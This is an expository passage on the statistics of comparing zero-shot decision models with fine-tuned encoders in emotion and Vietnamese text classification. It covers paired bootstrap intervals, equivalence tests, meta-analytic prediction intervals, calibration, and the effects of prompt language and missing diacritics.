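The South Slavic study concluded that prompting can match fine-tuning, and the study of the Ibom languages called a zero-shot model competitive with fine-tuned encoders. Such claims usually rest on two similar averages, but averages can be similar by chance, and a small test set may not reveal a difference that matters. Piccolo and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the best zero-shot systems equal fine-tuned encoders in emotion classification. The averages suggest that the two are equal, but the tests could not confirm it.

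### Datasets and systems

The team took ten public datasets of tweets, Reddit posts, Facebook posts and online comments in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They kept only texts with exactly one of four emotions (joy, sadness, anger or fear) and removed 5,237 texts that had more than one. The test splits contain 12,633 texts in total.

Five zero-shot systems classified every test text: the decision models Jev, OpenAI Decisions and Strands Decider 2B, and the generative models GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-2B. They all received the same question and class descriptions in Italian, because the team had an Italian application in mind. The team wrote four versions of the question and averaged the scores over them, so it used no labels to choose a prompt.

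For comparison, Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of XLM-R that had already been trained to classify emotions. The tabularisai model was trained on synthetic texts in 23 languages, and XLM-EMO was trained on emotion datasets in 19. They gave each encoder a new output layer, fine-tuned it separately on each dataset with three random seeds, and tested every resulting classifier on every dataset to get both in-domain and out-of-domain scores. XLM-EMO's original training data included SemEval-2018, the source of two of the datasets, so comparisons with it use the other eight.

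### The paired bootstrap

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two systems depends on which texts happen to be in the test set. It has three steps:

1. Draw as many texts as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both systems' macro-F1 on these texts and subtract one from the other.
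3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.

The middle 95 per cent of the differences form a 95 per cent interval. To compare averages over ten datasets, the team resampled all ten test sets in each round and averaged the ten differences. The method works with any metric (*Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, 2022), which is useful for macro-F1 because its standard error has no simple formula. But it assumes that the test set represents the whole population of texts. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) warns that this makes the method less effective for small test sets.

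The test split of BRIGHTER, a German Reddit dataset, contains each of its 1,431 texts twice. Piccolo and colleagues resampled groups of identical texts, because treating the copies as independent would make the interval too narrow.

"Paired" means that both systems are scored on the same resampled texts. If a resample contains many hard texts, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. Pairing helps more when the systems make the same mistakes more often. Suppose two systems each classify 80 per cent of 1,000 texts correctly. If only one of the two is right on 40 of the texts, the standard error of the difference is √40/1000, or 0.6 points, and a 90 per cent interval extends about one point either side. If there are 240 such texts, it extends about 2.5 points. Equal performance is therefore much easier to show for two closely related systems than for two very different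 ones.

### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference between the scores were zero. If the result is non-significant, the true difference might be zero, or the test set might be too small to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a psychology journal, almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

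A test can rule out differences large enough to matter, though it cannot show that a difference is exactly zero. The researcher first chooses a margin, which Piccolo and colleagues set at 0.02 macro-F1, or two points. One test then checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −0.02 or lower, and a second checks whether they rule out one of +0.02 or higher. If the data rule out both at the 5 per cent level, the systems count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.02 and +0.02. The interval is 90 per cent because each test allows a 5 per cent error on its own side. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

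Piccolo and colleagues checked for equivalence first. If a comparison failed that test, they checked whether the difference was statistically significant, and called the result inconclusive if it was not. Four of their comparisons show the possible outcomes:

| Comparison | Mean difference | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions minus GPT-6 Luna | +0.001 | −0.005 to +0.007 | Equivalent |
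| Jev minus tabularisai, in-domain | −0.009 | −0.040 to +0.007 | Inconclusive |
| Strands Decider 2B minus tabularisai, in-domain | −0.048 | −0.075 to −0.036 | Different |
| Qwen3.5-2B minus tabularisai, in-domain | −0.145 | −0.163 to −0.132 | Different |

Whether two scores count as equivalent depends on the margin as well as the data. *NOLLI* (2026) compares language models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, using a margin of ten points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. For the emotion study, two points is a reasonable margin because the best and worst of three seeds differed by about that much on a single dataset.

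### Jev against in-domain fine-tuning

Jev averaged 0.9 points below tabularisai (0.708 versus 0.717). The data rule out an advantage of more than two points for Jev, but not a deficit of that size, because the interval extends to −4.0. The two would therefore count as equivalent only with a margin of at least about four points. GPT-6 Luna and OpenAI Decisions gave nearly the same result, as did the comparisons with XLM-EMO. The study supports the claim that Jev is probably no more than four or five points worse than fine-tuning on average over these datasets, but not that it matches fine-tuning.

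The study had no realistic chance of showing equivalence within two points. That would require an interval less than four points wide, and the intervals for the three best zero-shot systems were 4.5 to 5.8 points wide, so even an observed difference of zero would not have been enough. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that for a good chance of success they would have needed test sets four to seven times as large if the true difference were zero, and 9 to 23 times as large if it equaled the observed difference. The same test sets were large enough to show that OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna are equivalent within one point, because the two run on the same underlying model and mostly give the same answers.

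Jev's interval is also lopsided, reaching about three points below the mean and less than two above it. The likely cause is Universal Joy, a collection of Facebook posts with only one text labelled fear in its German test set and two in its French one. About 37 per cent of resamples of the German set leave out the only fear text. If a system also predicts no fear in such a resample, the software drops the class and averages F1 over the other three. For tabularisai, this would raise macro-F1 from about 0.51 to 0.68. If Jev predicts fear even once in the same resample, it still gets a zero for that class. Without the two Universal Joy sets, Jev's mean difference is +0.3 points and the interval is −2.3 to +2.4, so the result is still narrowly inconclusive.

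### Results on single datasets

The small average difference hides very large ones. The table gives Jev's macro-F1 minus that of in-domain tabularisai, in points:

| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER, German | 1,388 | 2,862 | +13.3 | 10 to 16 |
| MultiEmotions-It, Italian | 1,305 | 163 | +6.4 | −16 to 24 |
| SemEval-2018, Spanish | 2,368 | 1,908 | +3.2 | 1 to 5 |
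| EmoEvent, English | 1,995 | 553 | +2.0 | −3 to 7 |
| SemEval-2018, English | 4,257 | 2,149 | +0.1 | −2 to 2 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish | 2,569 | 725 | −0.4 | −4 to 3 |
| Universal Joy, German | 3,532 | 439 | −2.6 | −22 to 2 |
| EMit, Italian | 1,432 | 256 | −4.4 | −12 to 2 |
| Universal Joy, French | 3,800 | 474 | −8.2 | −21 to −4 |
| GoEmotions, English | 24,802 | 3,104 | −18.1 | −21 to −16 |

Jev was ahead on five datasets and behind on five, and on average it was 0.9 points behind. Without GoEmotions, it would be 1.0 points ahead on average, and without BRIGHTER, it would be 2.4 points behind.

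Four of the ten intervals exclude zero, but after correction for multiple comparisons only three of these results remain significant (BRIGHTER, GoEmotions and French Universal Joy, but not Spanish SemEval-2018). The team compared five zero-shot systems with two encoders, one on ten test sets and the other on eight, making 90 comparisons. If no true differences existed, about four or five would still look significant at the 5 per cent level. The team therefore applied Holm's procedure to the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true difference. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/90, the next below 0.05/89, and so on. Once one fails, it and all the larger ones count as non-significant.

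Such corrections used to be rare in language research. Dror and colleagues examined the papers at a leading 2017 conference and found that only 3 of the 110 that should have corrected for using several datasets did.

The main analysis gives each dataset equal weight. If each text has equal weight instead, the difference becomes detectable, with Jev 1.3 points behind (95 per cent interval −2.7 to −0.3). That figure understates the deficit because the copies make every BRIGHTER text count twice, and BRIGHTER is Jev's best dataset. Counting each of its texts once increases the deficit to about 3.1 points. Weighting datasets equally seems better for someone with a new dataset, since the size of GoEmotions is no reason to expect the new dataset to resemble it.

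### Predicting the result on a new dataset

The bootstrap accounts only for the random choice of texts within these ten datasets. Applying the results to an eleventh dataset also requires knowing how much the difference between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores varies across datasets. A random-effects meta-analysis estimates this variation. It assumes that each dataset has its own true difference, that these true differences have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the observed difference on each dataset is its true difference plus sampling error.

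Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that reporting only the mean is highly misleading. They constructed 80 artificial studies whose results varied widely but had the same estimated mean and standard error as eight real medical trials that agreed closely. A reader who saw only the mean and its interval could not tell the two sets apart.

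They proposed a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study should fall. For k datasets, with SE as the standard error of the estimated mean, it is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom and is about 2.31 for ten datasets. For Jev against in-domain tabularisai, the estimated mean is −0.011 and τ is 0.085. The published 95 per cent interval for the mean, −0.074 to 0.052, implies a standard error of about 0.028. The prediction interval is therefore

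−0.011 ± 2.31 × √(0.085² + 0.028²) = −0.011 ± 0.207

or about −0.22 to +0.20. On a new dataset, either approach could win by 20 points.

More datasets would reduce the standard error but not τ. Even if μ and τ were known exactly, the interval would extend almost 17 points either side of the mean. Larger test sets would not narrow it much either, since an estimated 97 per cent of the variation between datasets is real and not due to sampling.

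Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend also reporting the proportion of comparable studies in which the effect would be large enough to matter. If that threshold is set at two points, the estimates above imply that Jev would be better by more than two points on about 36 per cent of new datasets and fine-tuning on about 46 per cent. The two would be within two points of each other on only 18 per cent. So even if the averages over all possible datasets were equal, calling the two methods equal would poorly describe what a typical user would find.

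These percentages are rough. They assume that the true differences are normally distributed. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* identifies the same assumption behind the prediction interval. Ten datasets are too few to check this assumption, and two of them, GoEmotions and BRIGHTER, largely determine τ. The formula also applies only to datasets similar to these ten, so it can't predict the result for, say, Yorùbá customer messages with 20 classes.

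### Label conventions and training-set size

On GoEmotions, all three leading zero-shot systems scored 17 to 22 points below both encoders. One possible reason is the dataset's broad definition of joy. Its annotators used fine-grained emotion labels, and an official mapping combined many of the positive ones into joy. An annotator might label an indignant comment as approval because it agrees with someone, and the mapping could then turn it into joy. An encoder can learn this definition from 24,802 examples, but a zero-shot system has only the everyday meaning of "joy" and a short description.

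The errors fit this explanation. Of the 2,034 test texts labelled joy, Jev classified 306 as anger and 169 as sadness, compared with 126 and 40 for the in-domain encoder. F1 on joy was 0.82 for Jev and 0.93 for tabularisai, which accounts for less than 3 of the 18 points. But the misclassified joy texts also lower precision on the other classes. Only 320 test texts are labelled sadness, so the 169 joy texts wrongly added to that class would limit Jev's precision on it to 65 per cent even if it found every sad text.

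Fear contributes the largest part of the gap, about 7 points, with an F1 of 0.43 for Jev and 0.72 for tabularisai. The difference on fear is harder to explain in the same way, because the published counts do not show whether joy texts were responsible. The test set has 89 texts labelled fear, so a modest number of wrong predictions would be enough to produce this difference.

Training-set size is the other obvious explanation. GoEmotions has almost six times as many training texts as the next largest dataset, and BRIGHTER, where Jev won by 13 points, has one of the smallest training sets. Across the ten datasets, the rank correlation between training-set size and Jev's lead was −0.71, or −0.60 without GoEmotions. But EMit and MultiEmotions-It have about as few training texts as BRIGHTER, and Jev had no significant advantage on either. Something else about BRIGHTER must matter too, such as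 its source or how its annotators worked.

Fine-tuning the encoder on random samples of GoEmotions, starting with about 1,400 texts, could separate the two explanations. The labelling convention would be the better explanation if the encoder still beat Jev easily with so few texts, and the size of the training set would be the better one if the encoder's lead disappeared. Piccolo and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, so their results can't show how many labels are needed to make fine-tuning worthwhile.

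### Encoders fine-tuned on other data

In-domain fine-tuning requires labelled texts from the target source, which many users don't have. They could use an encoder that someone has fine-tuned on a different emotion dataset, but this works much less well. Out of domain, tabularisai lost 16.3 points and XLM-EMO 9.5. A user without labels could also take one of the public emotion models as it is. The table shows Jev's average lead over each of these alternatives, in points:

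| Alternative to Jev | Test sets | Jev's lead | 95% interval | Prediction interval for a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 10 | 15.5 | 13.7 to 16.9 | −1 to 32 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | 8 | 8.3 | 6.3 to 10.2 | −13 to 29 |
| tabularisai, public version | 10 | 18.3 | 16.3 to 20.0 | 8 to 29 |
| XLM-EMO, public version | 8 | 6.3 | 4.1 to 8.6 | −15 to 27 |

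All four of Jev's leads are clear on these datasets, but only those over tabularisai are likely to hold in general. The comparison with XLM-EMO matters more because XLM-EMO is the better public model, and the prediction intervals for that comparison include large losses for Jev. Still, a user with no labels cannot tell in advance which datasets would produce those losses, so Jev is the better default.

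The out-of-domain figures average over all the other datasets, including poor matches for the target. Piccolo and colleagues also compared Jev with the best source for each test set, chosen by looking at the test scores. This gives the encoders an unfair advantage, but Jev still led tabularisai by 7.1 points and XLM-EMO by 4.8.

Fine-tuning on a different emotion dataset from the one being tested can lower a model's score. The public XLM-EMO averaged 0.616 on the eight test sets, but 0.596 after fine-tuning on one of the other datasets. It may have lost some of what it had learned from a broader collection. Fine-tuning on another dataset improved tabularisai from 0.525 to 0.553, perhaps because its original training texts were synthetic.

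The language of the source dataset mattered less than one might expect. With a source in the same language as the test set, tabularisai scored 4.2 points higher on average, while XLM-EMO showed no detectable difference. The best source was often the same collection in another language, such as French Universal Joy for German Universal Joy. Poor transfer between datasets that differ in both language and origin is therefore weak evidence that language is the problem.

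### Output format and training

Strands Decider 2B scored 9.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-2B, although both come from the same base model. Piccolo and colleagues tested whether the gap came from the output format, since Strands Decider gives a probability for each option and Qwen3.5-2B writes its answer. They used label scoring on Qwen3.5-2B, which gives it the same output format as Strands Decider without further training. Its macro-F1 changed by 0.1 points, well within a one-point equivalence margin, and Strands Decider was still 9.6 points ahead.

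The advantage must therefore come from training. Strands Decider scored within two points of its larger teacher, Qwen3.5-4B. But its undocumented training data may have included labelled emotion texts, so its lead is not clear evidence of better zero-shot ability. It also outperformed every other zero-shot system on GoEmotions, scoring 0.651 against Jev's 0.598, which could mean it had learned something closer to how that dataset labels joy.

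The method of combining a label's token log-probabilities had a small effect. Averaging them lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score by 1.2 points compared with having the model generate its answer, but summing them did not lower it.

*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) supports the same conclusion on other tasks. It reads option probabilities directly from existing language models and finds that they are competitive with purpose-built decision models. On emotions, Jev and GPT-6 Luna were also equivalent within one point, though only narrowly. *Emo-Jev*, an earlier study that Piccolo and colleagues cite, put Jev more than four points behind the best of five language models, at 0.629 against 0.673. That study used different datasets, including ones for sarcasm and humour, and ran each test only once.

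### Variation across four prompts

The four versions of the question differ in wording and in the order of the emotions. Each emotion appears once in every position, so a system that favours the first option does not favour any one emotion overall. The team measured the standard deviation of macro-F1 across the four versions and averaged it over the datasets. They called a system stable if the upper end of the 90 per cent interval was below two points.

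Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna were stable, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 points. Strands Decider narrowly missed the stability threshold. Qwen3.5-2B had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Its best and worst prompts were 31 points apart on MultiEmotions-It, so the result of a single-prompt test could depend heavily on the prompt chosen. It also chose the first option about 36 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 25 per cent.

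Some of the variation is unrelated to the prompt, because Jev and GPT-6 Luna can each give different answers to the same request. When the team repeated all four versions of the prompt, Jev gave the same answer 98.9 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Luna 95.4 per cent. Repeating a prompt changed GPT-6 Luna's score about as much as rewording it did.

The language of the instructions mattered only for the smaller generative models. On the German, Spanish and French datasets, writing the instructions in the language of the text rather than in Italian raised Qwen3.5-2B's score by 6.2 points and Qwen3.5-4B's by 1.5. The three leading systems' scores changed by less than a point.

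This is much less variation than AfroBench found with GPT-4o, whose best hate speech prompt scored 14 points above its average. Newer models may be more robust, but the test was also easier. All four questions ask for the main emotion in slightly different words, and the class descriptions never change. The study did not test a prompt that described joy as GoEmotions defines it, which might have made a larger difference.

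### Calibration before and after rescaling

Someone who wants to send uncertain texts to a human needs probabilities that match how often the answers are right, as well as a good macro-F1. To measure this calibration, Piccolo and colleagues sorted each system's answers into 15 bins by the probability of the chosen class. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

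ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Temperature scaling can often reduce this error. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T before the softmax:

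p(class k) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. For example, suppose a model gives joy a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three emotions 0.02. With T = 1.4, about the value that suited Jev, joy falls to 0.84. The fine-tuned encoders were far more overconfident than Jev and needed a T of 2.8 on average, which lowers joy to 0.57.

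| System | Error as returned | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, label scoring | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label scoring | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| tabularisai, in-domain | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| XLM-EMO, in-domain | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| tabularisai, out-of-domain | 22.6 | 5.9 |
| XLM-EMO, out-of-domain | 19.5 | 5.9 |

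Before rescaling, the decision models were better calibrated than the in-domain encoders, but rescaling removed the difference. Choosing T requires labelled texts, which anyone who has fine-tuned an encoder in-domain already has. Better calibration is therefore a weak reason to prefer a decision model over in-domain fine-tuning.

The advantage is more useful against an encoder trained on other data, because the user then has no target labels for choosing T. Even with the T that suited its own dataset, an encoder had an error of 10 to 12 points on other datasets, no better than the decision models without rescaling. Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest error without rescaling, so good calibration does not require a decision model.

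Jev's figures apply only to this list of four emotions. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that adding any option to a question changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival. Adding "disgust" to the list could therefore change the odds Jev gives anger over sadness, even for a text that expresses no disgust. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoided the problem but lowered accuracy by about nine points.

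Texts that express two emotions raise a further difficulty, because a text that is both sad and angry might get a high probability for sadness and a low one for anger. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a question needed two passages to support its answer but most of the probability went to one of them. Piccolo and colleagues removed texts with two emotions, so their calibration results do not cover this case.

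### Limits of the study

Four broad emotions and single-label texts probably favour zero-shot systems, since most people would agree on what joy and anger are. Fine-tuning had a much larger advantage on the benchmarks with 40 or 60 intents, and the emotion study doesn't contradict those results. The languages are also all well covered by pre-training data. German comes only from Reddit and Facebook, and French only from Facebook, so the study can't separate the effect of a language from that of its source.

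All ten datasets are public and the training data of Jev and GPT-6 Luna are unknown, so these systems could score lower on texts they were not trained on. Their makers can also change them without notice, so a later run might give different results.

Piccolo and colleagues wrote their hypotheses and analysis plan after seeing every system's mean score but before running any paired test, and they did not preregister the plan. They knew that the leading systems were about a point behind, so they could have chosen a margin that suited the result. There is little sign that this affected the main verdict, since Jev's comparison with tabularisai would also be inconclusive with a three-point margin. They also chose the three leading zero-shot systems after seeing the scores, which could exaggerate how good those systems are. But the third-best was almost four points ahead of the fourth, so a slightly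 different sample of texts would probably have produced the same three.

The later analyses deserve more caution because the team added the meta-analysis, the label-scoring control and the calibration comparisons, and set the rules for judging prompt stability, after the first results. The wide prediction interval is still convincing because it reflects a 31-point swing between BRIGHTER and GoEmotions that is visible without a statistical model. The correlation with training-set size is less reliable because it is based on ten datasets that differ in many other ways.

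## Experiments that change the instructions, the language or the spelling

A score depends on the texts, the labels and how the researcher asks the question, and a single test can't separate these influences. To isolate one, researchers keep the model and the texts the same, change one feature of the input and measure how the score changes. Piccolo and colleagues did this when they reworded their emotion question. The same design works for the language of the instructions and for the spelling or language of the texts.

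The change in score is a net figure. If a new prompt corrects 80 wrong answers and spoils 75 right ones on a test of 1,000 examples, accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, although at least 155 answers have changed. It is also hard to change one feature of a prompt alone, because translating an instruction also changes its length and shades of meaning.

### Four decision models on Vietnamese texts

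In October 2026, Ha and colleagues tested Jev and three small decision models on 12 Vietnamese datasets, one of which has two sets of labels, making 13 settings. They gave the models no labelled examples. For reference, they list scores for a fine-tuned version of PhoBERT, an encoder pre-trained only on Vietnamese. The table gives macro-F1 with the labels described in English:

| Setting | LAYA | GLiNER2.5 | Quyet | Jev | PhoBERT, fine-tuned |
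|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, education (NEU-ESC) | 14.8 | 27.1 | 23.1 | 37.3 | 62.7 |
| Topic, student feedback (UIT-VSFC) | 46.0 | 49.0 | 63.6 | 74.4 | 78.1 |
| Emotion (UIT-VSMEC) | 31.9 | 5.1 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Hate speech (ViHSD) | 38.4 | 6.3 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Toxic comments (UIT-ViCTSD) | 58.1 | 50.9 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Customer complaints (UIT-ViOCD) | 39.0 | 58.4 | 87.0 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
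| Sentiment, student feedback (UIT-VSFC) | 45.7 | 39.5 | 64.5 | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| Intent, flights (PhoATIS) | 19.9 | 27.7 | – | 79.3 | – |
| Intent, medical questions (ViMQ) | 38.0 | 38.8 | 37.2 | 80.2 | 89.5 |
| Inference (ViNLI) | 46.7 | 23.6 | 48.5 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Inference, adversarial (ViANLI) | 31.2 | 20.3 | 33.0 | 53.5 | – |
| Inference, medical (ViMedNLI) | 57.3 | 24.0 | 59.0 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
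| Inference (vnNLI) | 71.8 | 32.2 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 73.8 |

Jev was the best of the four decision models in 11 settings. PhoBERT beat it in nine of the 11 settings where both have a macro-F1 score, and scored 4.9 points higher on average over all 11. Jev led by an average of 4.0 points on the three inference settings, but PhoBERT led by an average of 8.2 points on the other eight, including sentiment (82.8 against 73.4).

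Jev's lead on inference comes entirely from vnNLI, where English text may have put PhoBERT at a disadvantage. The dataset comes from a challenge on "Vietnamese and English-Vietnamese textual entailment", so some pairs probably contain an English sentence. On the other two inference datasets with a PhoBERT score, the two models scored within a third of a point of each other. Missing entries in PhoBERT's column also suggest that its scores come from earlier papers, which may have used different training methods.

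Many of Jev's errors are disagreements with the annotators about what a label covers. PhoATIS labels a request for flights leaving after 5 p.m. as "flight", but Jev chose the combined label for flight and flight time. In 140 of its 169 errors on that dataset, Jev picked the right intent plus an extra one. Accepting those answers would raise its accuracy from 81.1 to 96.8 per cent, above PhoBERT's 90.8. That scoring is too generous, because it would reward any system that always added an extra intent, but the result suggests that Jev could identify the right intent in nearly all the requests.

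The sentiment results are similar. The annotators labelled only 167 of the 3,166 student comments neutral, but each of the four models labelled at least 395 neutral. One comment labelled neutral by the models says that the teacher presents the material accurately and clearly. The annotators took this as praise, though it also roughly fits the request's description of "neutral", which covers factual or descriptive text.

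Ha and colleagues also list scores for five general-purpose generative models, which they took from earlier work. The 2024 paper they cite is older than two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so it is unclear which prompts produced the scores. GPT-4.1 leads Jev by 7.7 points on emotions, and GPT-4o leads it by 7.2 on medical inference. But on intents in medical questions, GPT-4.1 is almost 16 points behind Llama 3.3 70B. That gap is smaller than one would expect from a failed prompt, but strange if both models had good prompts. These figures are too uncertain to rank Jev against the generative models.

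### Label descriptions in English, Vietnamese or both

Each option in a request to a decision model has a name and a description. Ha and colleagues kept the names fixed and wrote the descriptions in English, in Vietnamese or in both. The changes below are relative to English and cover the 12 settings that all four models completed:

| Model | Macro-F1 with English | Vietnamese, mean change | Vietnamese, range across settings | Both, mean change |
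|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.2 | −0.1 | −1.3 to +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Quyet | 53.6 | +0.4 | −14.2 to +21.1 | −5.5 |
| LAYA | 43.2 | +1.4 | −5.2 to +13.3 | −4.5 |
| GLiNER2.5 | 31.3 | −7.3 | −22.5 to +0.6 | −9.8 |

Jev's three averages are within 0.35 points of one another. They exclude the flight requests, which have too many options for Quyet. On those requests, Jev scored 4.8 points lower with Vietnamese descriptions.

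Quyet's average score changed little, but its results on two datasets changed a lot, in opposite directions. On ViNLI, Vietnamese descriptions corrected 682 of its answers and made 151 correct ones wrong, largely because it got better at telling "neutral" from "other". On ViHSD, they corrected 147 answers and made 1,247 wrong, and Quyet labelled more harmless posts as offensive. Each language had only one set of descriptions, so the cause could be the language or the particular wording. For example, the Vietnamese description of "offensive" may have sounded broader than the English one.

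The bilingual descriptions contained everything in the English ones, yet three of the four models did worse with them. Something besides the information in the descriptions, such as their length or an unfamiliar format, must therefore have affected these models' results. Such results do not support a general rule about the best language, because the right choice depends on the model and on which classes it tends to confuse. A user needs labelled texts to find it.

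Jev's results may have changed so little because it could still read the option names. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested this in *XDecideBench*, where models sorted voice-assistant commands into 60 intents. They translated the instructions and option descriptions into eight languages. Average performance hardly changed when the options kept their English names, but it fell clearly when they also replaced the names with neutral codes. When the descriptions were blank, nine of the ten hosted models followed the names. Translating only the descriptions is therefore a weak test of whether a model can work entirely in another language.

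### Instructions in English or in the language of the text

Earlier work generally favoured English instructions, even for texts in other languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that English instructions are sufficient and often preferable when a model evaluates text in languages such as Spanish and Basque. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Mondshine and colleagues, which found that translating selected parts of a prompt into English generally worked better than writing the whole prompt in either English or the source language.

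Translating the instructions from English hardly affects Jev's accuracy. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, had it decide whether a proposed answer to an exam question was correct, in 22 languages besides English. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of the recall on correct and on incorrect answers) was 89.4 with English instructions and 89.2 with translated ones. When it had to choose the better of two responses, its accuracy was 67.4 with English instructions and 67.0 with translated ones. The translated requests used 13.5 per cent more tokens on the first task and 27.1 per cent more on the second, so the main reason to use English here is the lower cost.

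Šuppa and Kopčan found larger effects on XNLI, where they measured performance by Brier skill. The Brier score of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Skill compares the average score with that of a reference, here equal probabilities for all classes:

skill = 1 − Brier(model) / Brier(reference)

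With three classes, the reference scores 0.67. A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right class and 0.1 to each of the others scores 0.06, which is a skill of 0.91. If it assigns only 0.5 to the right class and 0.25 to each of the others, its skill is 0.44, although it still ranks the right class first. Skill can therefore change without any change in accuracy.

Translated instructions lowered average skill on XNLI by 0.022. The loss was 0.039 in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, but only 0.002 in German, French and Chinese. A language model had translated the instructions and no native speaker checked them, so poorer translations may explain part of the difference. The models also reacted very differently:

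| Decision model | Skill on five datasets, English instructions | Change on XNLI with translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 0.712 | −0.002 |
| Jev | 0.688 | +0.009 |
| Clef | 0.674 | −0.078 |
| d1 | 0.663 | −0.001 |
| Decision-1 | 0.651 | −0.046 |
| Clef-flash | 0.631 | −0.119 |
| Mercury | 0.611 | −0.005 |
| OpenAI Decisions (GPT-6 Luna) | 0.568 | +0.101 |
| Kev-4B | 0.449 | −0.015 |
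| Solar | 0.398 | −0.059 |

The losses don't grow towards the bottom of the table, so English instructions don't seem to help only weak models. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. pplx-decider and Clef have similar overall skill and, according to their makers, the same base model, Qwen3.8-27B, yet only Clef loses much. Differences in their later training are a more likely cause than overall skill. Where developers have documented that training, it is mostly in English, which may teach a model to expect English instructions.

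OpenAI Decisions may have gained by becoming less confident, without answering more questions correctly. Its skill on a broader collection of inference data was slightly below zero, which would happen if it were often confidently wrong. In that case, lower confidence alone could produce a large gain.

Model strength seems to matter more when the models differ greatly in size. Jev was much steadier than the three small models on Vietnamese, and in the emotion study the language of the instructions affected only the smaller generative models. Those models did better with instructions in the language of the text than with instructions in Italian, which does not contradict the findings in favour of English. English is a reasonable default for a strong model. For a weaker one, a trial on a few dozen labelled texts would be safer than assuming that either English or the language of the text will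 work better.

### Missing diacritics and informal spelling

Vietnamese uses diacritics to mark tones and to distinguish vowels. Without them, the words for "ghost" (ma), "mother" (má), "but" (mà) and "rice seedling" (mạ) are all spelled "ma". People often leave the marks out online and use abbreviations known as teencode, such as "ko" for "không" (not).

Ha and colleagues imitated these habits with software. They made three altered versions of each test set, one without diacritics, one with typing errors and one with teencode, and kept the original labels. Each model used whichever description language had given it the best average, which for Jev was both languages together. Jev's mean macro-F1 fell from 69.4 to 59.9 without diacritics. The table shows the average losses:

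| Change to the text | Characters altered | Jev | Quyet | LAYA | GLiNER2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diacritics | 18.3% | 9.5 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Typing errors | 4.9% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Teencode | 2.1% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing diacritics lowered Jev's score by far the most, but it also altered the most characters. For every 1 per cent of characters altered, Jev lost roughly half a point with missing diacritics and with teencode, and slightly more with typing errors. Omitting every diacritic is a big change, so the comparison doesn't show that diacritics are especially important to Jev's performance.

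The experiment also does not show how much of the loss a model could avoid. Without diacritics, some sentences are ambiguous even to a Vietnamese reader, while others are clear to a reader but split into tokens that are rare in the model's training data. Having people classify the stripped texts would separate the two causes. Jev's loss was largest on short, informal material, at 18.6 points on emotions and 16.1 on hate speech. It was only 3.5 points on vnNLI, perhaps because the English sentences in that dataset have no diacritics to lose. Removing diacritics altered 14 per cent of the characters in vnNLI, compared with about 20 per cent in the other inference datasets.

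Counts of changed answers can also mislead, because a model that gives nearly every text the same label has few answers likely to change when the text is damaged. GLiNER2.5 did this in several settings, so it was not necessarily as robust as Jev, although removing diacritics changed a similar share of their answers (19.8 per cent for GLiNER2.5 and 19.6 per cent for Jev). Typing errors raised LAYA's score on customer complaints by 9.6 points. LAYA had labelled 480 of 549 texts as non-complaints, and the errors happened to reduce this to 291, close to the true number of 270.

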